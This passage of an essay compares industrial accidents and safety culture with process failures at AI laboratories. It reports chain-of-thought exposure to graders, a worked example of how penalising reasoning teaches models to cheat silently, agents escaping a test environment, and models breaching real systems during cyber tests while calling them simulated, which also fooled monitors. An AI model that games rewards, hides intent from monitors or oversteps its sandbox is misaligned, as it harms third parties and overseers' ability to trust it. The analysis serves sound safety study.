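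Barkett and colleagues suggest a test of their theory but don't carry it out. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If standards are slipping, the policies should become more permissive after competitors act. Researchers could check the published revisions for these patterns, though the result may be unclear when a rival's release and a new safety finding come in the same month. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness won't help much if the pressures stay the same.

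### Trusting the output of AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument about AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He starts from the principle that software should never simply trust a language model's output. A model can make mistakes, and an attacker can manipulate it by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Other software should therefore check the output before anything acts on it.

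Rehberger argues that companies increasingly skip this protection. They leave out a safeguard temporarily, the product works, and the omission becomes normal. Eventually they may drop human oversight altogether "because 'it worked last time.'" He says that agents have already formatted hard drives and wiped a live database by mistake, and that the same misplaced trust would help an attacker.

The calculation for the shuttle also applies here. An agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without harm could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, which at 10,000 tasks a day would mean up to 30 failures. The record is even less informative about attacks, because the formula works only if future tasks are like past ones, and an attacker looks for situations that the agent handles badly. A year of handling ordinary emails safely is weak evidence that the agent will handle a malicious one safely.

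It's less clear that the companies have normalised the risk in Vaughan's sense. NASA's engineers believed the shuttle was safe to fly, whereas AI companies, as Rehberger himself points out, warn users that an agent could compromise their systems and sell it anyway. They may have decided the benefits are worth the risk. His argument fits users better, since someone who has approved a hundred harmless actions may well approve the next one without reading it.

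Even experienced users notice this in themselves. The programmer Simon Willison had kept his careful professional work with AI agents separate from "vibe coding", in which people accept code without reviewing it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he describes the "disturbing realization" that the two were converging.

Willison has also predicted that this drift will end in an AI equivalent of the *Challenger* disaster, probably a huge security breach. *Simon Willison on Agentic Engineering and the Future of Code*, a summary of a 2026 interview, notes that he had made this prediction every six months for three years and it had not come true. Six half-years without such a disaster are only weak evidence against him, because they rule out only a chance above about 39 per cent in each half-year. They don't support his prediction either, and it is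 hard to disprove because it has no deadline.

### Hindsight, missing cases and useful workarounds

Anyone who knows the outcome can find warning signs in the events that led to it. Rasmussen observes that people routinely depart from written instructions, so after an accident investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. Vaughan's work shows how differently the O-ring damage looked to people who did not know an accident would follow. But some of the evidence against NASA does not depend on hindsight. Thiokol had calculated its maximum for erosion before engineers found the 0.171-inch damage, and some engineers objected to the launch before it took place.

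A harder problem is that researchers seldom study organisations that drifted and had no disaster. Suppose investigators find drift in nine out of ten disasters. If half of all similar organisations had drifted, those organisations would be nine times as likely to have a disaster as the rest. If nine in ten had drifted, they would be no more likely to have one. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in every industry it covered, including healthcare, rail and nuclear power. Those findings make it more likely that drift is real and widespread, but the more widespread it is, the less it helps to predict which organisation will have an accident.

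Comparing decisions within one organisation avoids part of this problem. Vaughan notes that NASA stopped flying to repair faults that everyone recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with faults whose danger was ambiguous and which the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The same people under the same pressures did not accept every fault, so an organisation should probably look for drift in how it handles the ambiguous ones.

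Defenders of workarounds object to the word "deviance". Hollnagel holds that work mostly goes right because people adjust to the conditions they find, which implies that many departures from procedure keep an organisation running safely. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can deliberately disrupt their own offices without walking out by following every rule. He adds that even nuclear power operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. Snook heads a section of his conclusions "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?", and "sailing" may be the better word when a crew changes course on purpose to suit the conditions.

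This is a strong argument against treating every departure from a procedure as a hazard. It is weaker when other people depend on the skipped step, because the person skipping it may not know what the others need it for. The spare wristband barcodes on hospital doorjambs helped nurses give medicine on time, but they made the scan useless to anyone who relied on it to identify the patient.

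## What high-hazard industries learned about concealed practice

Nuclear plants, oil refineries and aircraft factories depend on thousands of required steps that managers cannot watch. After a serious accident, official investigators may spend years reconstructing the work. Their reports describe in unusual detail what workers did and what managers and regulators believed the workers were doing.

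Safety researchers also took the idea of safety culture from the nuclear industry. The term refers to the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards when nobody is inspecting.

### What safety culture means

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. Others used the term without agreeing on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is no longer limited to nuclear plants.

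Safety culture still has no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB. One alternative it lists is "The way we do things around here". By that definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, whereas under INSAG's definition an organisation that neglects its hazards doesn't have one.

INSAG divided safety culture into what managers provide and how staff respond. It said managers should assign responsibilities clearly, employ enough people and avoid rewarding output at the expense of safety. Staff should ask questions, report problems and work carefully, which includes "forgoing shortcuts". INSAG accepted that managers must sometimes discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but warned against doing so in a way that encourages others to conceal errors.

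It also held that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. In the appeals office, a clerk who ticks "checked" on every summary without opening the file is following the procedure only in form.

### How to measure it

INSAG argued that attitudes, though invisible, have visible effects. An assessor can ask staff whether they follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, or count the repairs waiting and check how long safety equipment has been out of service. The group expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it wrote detailed questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

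Many organisations give workers questionnaires, typically asking how strongly they agree with statements such as "My manager would stop a job that became unsafe", and then average the answers. Researchers usually call the result the safety climate, meaning workers' shared perceptions at the time of the survey.

Self-reports miss habits that people don't notice. Caroline Pike, who advises national experts for the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". A clerk who thinks that reading a summary for sense counts as checking it would agree with the statement "I always check my work".

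Workers may also understand the questions differently from the people who wrote them. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, investigators interviewed 15 people from the production line, including managers and contractors. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that most of them associated "safety culture" with occupational health and safety. If they had rated their factory's safety culture highly, they might have been thinking of its precautions against falls rather than its controls to prevent missing bolts.

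### Tokaimura and the unapproved manual

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of enriched uranium. Too much enriched uranium in a compact container can start a nuclear chain reaction. The licensed process prevented this by limiting the amount in each batch and by mixing the solution in a tall, narrow column, where too many neutrons escape for a reaction to keep going.

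JCO, which ran the plant, had its workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets because it was quicker. This method was in the company's working manual, but the regulator had not approved it. On the day of the accident, the workers went further than the manual and poured the solution into a wide tank intended for a later stage. The tank's limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and it held about 16 when a chain reaction began. The reaction lasted about 20 hours. Two of the three workers died from the radiation, and the authorities told about 310,000 people living nearby to stay indoors.

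JCO's own manual described the bucket method, but the method was hidden from the regulator, whose licence described a different process. New workers could learn to use buckets and reasonably believe they were following the rules. An auditor who compared their work only with the manual would have found that it complied, and would have missed the problem unless they also compared the manual with the licence.

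### Texas City and the falling injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. The procedure required them to fill a 170-foot tower to a depth of about 6.5 feet and then let an automatic valve hold the level steady. Instead, they pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and shortly before the explosion it showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet.

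The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had put close to the unit. This account comes from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

The operators had not suddenly abandoned a procedure that everyone else followed. The investigators examined computer records of all 19 times that workers had started the unit since April 2000, including the last:

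| What happened during the start-up | Number of start-ups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| The liquid rose above the range of the gauge | 15 |
| It stayed above that range for more than an hour | 8 |
| The pressure went above its alarm limit | 14 |
| Level and pressure both stayed within their limits | 1 |

Operators overfilled the tower because the liquid level tended to swing up and down during a start-up, and a level that fell too low could damage a furnace. They knew about that danger but not about the danger of too much liquid. Managers had also let the written procedure go out of date, and they allowed operators to mark steps "not applicable" without assessing the risk.

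The refinery's computers had recorded these departures for five years, yet engineers and supervisors told investigators they were unaware of them. BP had a program for reporting when equipment went outside its safe limits, but it wasn't fully working and did not detect high levels in the tower. Nobody needed to hide the overfilling, because the people who could have stopped it weren't looking at the data.

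Senior managers paid more attention to injuries. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The CSB takes those numbers from a separate review by a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel also concluded that BP's board had not ensured effective management of process safety, which in this industry means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.

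Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they can improve while the risk of an explosion gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refinery has 100 injuries a year and a 1 in 50 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Managers campaign to prevent falls but cut maintenance. Injuries drop to 70, while the chance of an explosion doubles to 1 in 25. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.3 to 0.6 a year. But there is a 96 per cent chance of no explosion that year, and if there is none, the managers can report a 30 per cent improvement in safety.

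Bonuses may have made this worse. In 2002 the refinery completed 95 per cent of its planned actions on process safety. The next year it removed this measure from the bonus formula, and by 2004 the completion rate had fallen to 79 per cent. The refinery's process safety manager pointed out the timing. Budget cuts and frequent changes of leadership could also have contributed.

BP's leaders did receive warnings. In late 2004, the head of the refinery hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to assess its safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. It reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and warned of a tendency to tick boxes and then forget about the risk. The refinery's managers accepted the findings. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery summarised them for supervisors and added that the year's safety performance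 so far "may be the best ever". A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned inspection of process safety at the refinery, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and BP paid a $21 million fine. Some of those violations may have been recent, but with so many, a thorough inspection before the explosion would probably have found plenty.

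### The door plug and the missing record

Some Boeing 737s have a door plug, a panel that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't need. Four bolts stop it from sliding upwards and coming loose. In September 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, staff found five damaged rivets beside the plug on a new aircraft. Someone had to take out the bolts and open the plug so that a supplier's mechanics could replace the rivets.

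Boeing's procedure required a "removal record" for this job, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required an inspection afterwards. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that nobody had created one. On 19 September somebody closed the plug without the bolts, and other workers later covered it with insulation and interior panels. On 5 January 2024 the plug blew out at about 14,800 feet as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries.

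The failure may have been an honest mistake rather than a hidden shortcut. No one who spoke to the investigators said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, so the NTSB could not determine whether that person understood the need for a record. Boeing's instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where one was required. Only the factory's door team was allowed to do the job. Its one member with experience of opening plugs was on leave on both days, and none of the team was on duty when the plug was closed.

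Two checks on the same repair show why the error got through. On 6 September, one of the supplier's mechanics recorded that the rivets had been replaced. (He later said he had confused the aircraft with another one.) Boeing's quality staff found the rivets "just painted over" and rejected the work. Two weeks later, a Boeing inspector gave final approval without looking at the aircraft, by confirming that someone had signed for every listed step. Nobody had created a removal record, so the list didn't mention the bolts and no signature was missing.

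There were other traces of the work. On 17 September, someone wrote in the log that staff used to coordinate repairs that any removal "needs to [be] written first". The next morning, someone added that a mechanic was opening the door. On the evening of 19 September, workers discussing the interior by text message shared a photograph of the closed plug in which three of the four bolt positions were visible, all empty. Anyone who had compared these traces with the official records could have noticed that the removal record was missing.

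Official records alone give false reassurance. A review in January 2024 found documents for 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a door plug during production, and every one had a removal record. But the search could not find undocumented openings, such as the one on this aircraft. Physical inspections provided better evidence. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered checks on 171 aircraft, and inspectors found the bolts in place on every aircraft they examined. Missing bolts were therefore rare, although workers may sometimes have opened a plug without a record and then put the bolts back correctly.

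In the year to September 2023, the FAA audited the factory 76 times and listed 68 suspected rule violations, none of which cited the instruction on removals. Yet the FAA and Boeing had dealt with 16 compliance problems involving that instruction since 2018, and Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in a decade. The NTSB criticised the FAA for using systems that could not connect such repeated problems.

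Boeing has since designed a plug that depends less on paperwork. The interior panels won't fit over it unless extra retaining devices are engaged, and removed bolts will hang visibly from cords. If the FAA certifies the design, a worker could spot missing bolts even if nobody created a record.

### Do better survey scores mean fewer accidents?

The Texas City survey identified serious problems two months before the explosion, but it is only one case. Investigators rarely look as closely at refineries where workers are equally frightened but no explosion happens. A better test is to compare survey scores and injuries across many workplaces. Meta-analyses, which pool many such studies, generally find that workplaces with better scores have somewhat fewer injuries.

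A real association of this kind can still be a poor guide to the risk at a particular workplace. Suppose the correlation between scores and injury rates is −0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Scores would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in injury rates. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of workplaces in the better-scoring half would have below-average injury rates, compared with 44 per cent of the others. A regulator who inspected only the workplaces with poor scores would miss many of the dangerous ones.

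A correlation also doesn't prove that a better safety climate prevents injuries. Injuries may instead lower safety climate ratings, because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to rate their managers' commitment to safety lower. Or something else may cause both, such as worn-out equipment that injures people and convinces them that managers don't care. Surveying workers before counting injuries helps with the first problem but not the second, since the equipment may have been bad for years.

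Poor reporting can also distort the comparison. A Texas City business plan from March 2005 warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". A workplace like that may have a terrible safety climate but few recorded injuries. If its managers then win workers' trust, recorded injuries may rise even though no more people are getting hurt.

Disasters are too rare for this kind of comparison to work well. If a good safety culture halved the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, and researchers followed 100 sites of each kind for ten years, they should expect two disasters at the sites with a poor culture and one at the sites with a good one. There would still be roughly a 39 per cent chance that the sites with a good culture had at least as many disasters as the sites with a poor one. Studies of everyday injuries can't stand in for studies of disasters,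 because at Texas City injuries and the danger of an explosion moved in opposite directions.

### What AI companies could take from these industries

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating mistakes that safety researchers already understand. They object to treating AI as so new that its safety has to be worked out from scratch.

One of the mistakes they describe is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the appearance of safety without changing how it works. BP staff at Texas City had marked a review of trailer locations as complete without doing any significant analysis of the hazards. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies that publish documents about their models or run voluntary safety tests. Such a test achieves little if leaders regularly release products that fail it.

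The paper notes that there is little research on whether the many competing formats for describing datasets and models make anyone safer. Documents can help when staff use them to make decisions and investigate failures. Otherwise they may become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase the paper takes from Michael Power's work on auditing.

They want traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the requirements and decisions behind it. Software developers already have part of this, because their tools automatically record every change to the code. But developers often record the reasons for a change haphazardly or not at all. In the appeals office, the change history might show that the supplier switched to a new model on 3 May, but not who decided that its error rate was acceptable or on what evidence.

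An agreement can sometimes change incentives. Large technology companies use "error budgets" to keep their services running. Managers decide in advance how much disruption they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds the limit, its engineers can delay new features. Leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but the process makes this harder, for example by requiring a formal review. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works partly because companies lose out when their services fail. In the appeals office, a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the claimant, so the supplier has much less reason to accept a similar limit on errors, and regulation may have to provide the incentive.

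They also warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but the critic will change little without access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. This fits what happened at Texas City, where managers paid for a survey and accepted its findings, but the bonuses and budgets it criticised stayed largely the same.

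The paper's main weakness is that, like Barkett and colleagues' work on drift, it draws its lessons from disasters. We therefore can't judge how likely a disaster is at an AI company just from finding rushed work and bad incentives there. Kroll and colleagues cite studies in which people working on responsible AI complain that their organisation's structure and incentives hinder their work. These studies are evidence that the problems exist in AI companies, but they don't show how much harm the problems cause.

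More controversially, they reject framing safety around existential risk from hypothetical future AI, because they think it draws attention away from harm that real systems cause now. Their advice about incentives and traceability doesn't depend on this view. Someone who worries mainly about far more powerful AI also has reason to want companies to know whether their safety tests took place.

Risks from organisations are also getting harder to separate from risks from AI itself. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, both the failed containment and the agents' own behaviour mattered. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to satisfy a check without doing the work, whereas a refinery valve may stick but doesn't adapt to how people inspect it. Safety methods developed for mechanical parts may therefore need to change for AI agents.

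### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have fewer settled standards than these industries. Investigators could compare JCO's manual at Tokaimura with a licence, and Boeing's aircraft with an approved design. An outsider examining an AI company often has only the company's own policy, which may be vague or recently changed. Comparing the company's work with its promises is still useful, but a company can pass that test by promising very little.

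AI also lacks a long record of accidents. Refineries and airlines have operated for generations, so their engineers know many of the ways equipment fails. A few years with AI agents can't support precise estimates of rare failures, particularly when each new model behaves differently. AI companies therefore can't simply copy another industry's inspection intervals or limits on acceptable risk. They can still investigate small failures before a large one happens. BP didn't do this after earlier start-ups at Texas City went outside operating limits.

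Faster change makes some of the old lessons more important. The procedure at Texas City fell behind as engineers modified the unit over many years, whereas a company may replace an AI model several times in one year. After each change, somebody has to ask whether the required checks still make sense. An instruction as long as Boeing's would be a poor way to manage these changes, since workers struggled to follow Boeing's even when it was up to date.

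AI companies can record digital work much more fully than manufacturers can record physical work, which is a large advantage. At Boeing, investigators had to work out from undamaged bolt holes that the bolts had been missing, and the factory's security video was no use because Boeing kept it for only 30 days. A computer system can record every test of a model, every change to its settings and every time somebody opens a transcript. Kroll and colleagues consider software easier to trace completely than many physical products.

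This advantage may be worth little in practice, as Texas City shows. The refinery had five years of detailed computer records, but its managers didn't examine them. Logs are also better at recording what people do than whether they are paying attention. In the appeals office, the software could compare ticks with opened files and find every summary that the clerk approved without opening the file. It could not show whether a clerk who left a file open for twenty-five minutes had read it or been away from the desk.

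## How process failures went unnoticed at AI laboratories

Some process failures at AI laboratories went unnoticed for months despite detailed digital records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that they had accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the system that scored the model in training. Anthropic also discovered that security tests it believed were offline were connected to the internet.

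### Why developers leave reasoning unscored

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch cheating, such as making a task look finished without doing it. If they also deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, a model can avoid the deduction either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and developers can't tell from the score which it did.

Suppose an answer that looks right earns 10 points (the numbers here are invented). The model can solve the task honestly only half the time, so honest work earns 5 points on average, while cheating always earns 10. If nobody scores the reasoning, cheating openly in it earns as much as cheating silently, so training does not favour silence. If the developer then deducts 4 points for any mention of cheating, open cheating earns 6 points and silent cheating still earns 10. Deducting 8 points would make open cheating worse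 than honest work, but silent cheating would still earn the most. The developer would do better to fix the task so that cheating earns nothing.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning is informative when training does not score it. Training has never penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning, and training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. OpenAI therefore aims not to put strong pressure directly on the reasoning text.

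Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) expresses "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It claims only that a model probably can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about something without mentioning it in that text. If that is right, the text is more likely to reveal complicated plans than simple omissions.

### Anthropic's scoring code

Anthropic tries to keep its scoring code from accessing the chain of thought. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its April 2026 risk update, it failed to do so in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, or scored attempts at a task. The company blamed a technical error that affected tasks involving operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

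*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier exposures. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a later one.

| Models | What happened |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Graders could see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to prevent it |
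| Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate error exposed the reasoning, in about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes |

It is doubtful that the Opus 4 case was a process failure. If Anthropic had not yet decided to keep the model's reasoning hidden from graders, nobody skipped a required step.

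A grader that receives the reasoning doesn't always put pressure on it. A program that checks whether a number is correct might receive the whole text and ignore everything except the number. But in some of the Mythos Preview episodes, the text reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, researchers give a model a secret side task and check whether it can complete the task without revealing it. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The exposure might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and the test can't separate the two causes.

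Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains how the exposure happened. By the spring, the company was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring code that models practise on) faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each one. Anthropic traced the leaked reasoning to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

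In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could win by cheating. It put the flagged environments back into use only after fixing them.

Anthropic also found that the human reviewers vetting environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed ones in training longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a reviewer with a growing queue of warnings has much the same reason to hurry as a clerk with forty summaries to check.

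### How serious was the exposure?

Anthropic concluded in April that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. But it said the errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research criticises the process more than the damage. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error in Opus 4.6 so that reasoning could not leak again. Its larger worry is that a company that cannot ensure that training follows its plan cannot trust its safety tests either. For instance, a developer might accidentally train a model on material that resembles a test for deception, and the model would then pass the test without necessarily being more honest. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand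 more development work to AI systems, which may miss them too.

Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that every environment hid the reasoning. As an outsider, it estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, because an audit of 100 random samples would probably have revealed it, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work. Redwood concedes that the person reading the samples would have had to know that hidden reasoning was a goal, and that the smaller error would have been harder to find.

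Redwood does not treat the exposures as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that Mythos Preview was safe. Redwood expects the company to take more care over the steps that matter most to its safety argument. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the accidental exposures are not the main cause.

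The criticism of the process seems well founded, since Anthropic largely agreed with it and the problem recurred. The later figure of 2.7 per cent is lower than 8 per cent, but it is a minimum, and some of that training may have happened before the repairs. It is much less clear whether the exposures made any model more dangerous.

### OpenAI finds no clear damage

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free from this kind of pressure. OpenAI then disclosed similar errors in May 2026. It had built a system to detect them automatically, scanned earlier training runs, and found that some graders (language models that read and score transcripts) had been able to see the reasoning of several recent models.

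OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its findings. Redwood responded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI that the exposure probably did little harm. OpenAI had two main arguments:

- Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't.
- A measure of how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the exposure made no difference to its score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

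Both arguments are evidence against a large effect, but neither rules out a small one. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If, for example, graders without access disagree with each other 3 per cent of the time, the comparison could easily miss a further 1 per cent of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning.

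A rare effect might still matter because the training runs are enormous. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood imagines that in 0.1 per cent of those, the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked it down. That would be 15 attempts per million (Redwood's post gives ten times this, apparently by mistake), but the model might learn never to mention the goal. The overall measure would not change if the rest of the model's reasoning stayed the same.

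OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to models' reasoning. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model, yet the properties the researchers measured did not change. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might suppress rare admissions of bad intentions at a different speed, so Redwood wants OpenAI to test that directly.

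The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the exposure would otherwise have caused. They saw perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the exposure had suppressed signs of power-seeking or something equally worrying. But they added that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively, because the company stated some conclusions without sharing the data.

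Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental scoring. Models can learn uninformative reasoning by training on text from earlier models, and training on final answers can change how a model writes its reasoning. Either effect could matter more than the exposures OpenAI found.

### The tests that were supposed to be offline

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet. Its post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into real organisations' systems during these tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environments.

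Anthropic's instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment had a working connection, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company noticed the connection until July, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. When an exercise led a model to real systems, the instructions gave it a reason to treat those systems as part of the simulation.

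Anthropic's post doesn't say which company was supposed to make sure the environment was sealed. It lists checks by either side that might have caught the problem, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Responsibility is similarly unclear in the appeals office where the clerk and the adjudicator each assume that the other checks the summaries.

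Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on one line of defence, the configuration of the environment. A second might have limited the harm. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring its own use of AI agents, but that work missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

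Early reporting made the incidents sound more like an escape. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their testing environment. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment earlier in July. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency".

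### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic finds first |
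| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its findings |
| August | It discovers a set of transcripts that its search had missed, which leads to the January incident |
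| September | It reports the fourth incident and the results of a much wider search |

The first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so someone reading a small random sample would almost certainly have missed all six. Testing the internet connection would have been far easier and could have revealed the problem before any model misused the connection.

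Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. The company discovered this while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure helped the victims, but readers of the July post could easily have thought there were only three incidents.

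The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and a large amount of training data. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding all four known incidents is only a small test of the method's accuracy. A method that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any unknown ones.

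### What the models did with the connection

The organisations were at fault for the open connection. Anthropic changed its account of the models' role between July and September. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models' reasoning repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic largely took this at face value.

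By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that in July it had been too confident about what the models believed, when its only evidence was their own statements. The company had warned that reasoning text is an unreliable guide, but its first investigation relied heavily on such text.

The models behaved differently from one another:

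- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning called the surroundings simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
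- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped after realising its mistake, although in most replays it continued.

Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to hide their actions. In a simulated test built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Some of the company's new monitors, which read the models' reasoning text, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

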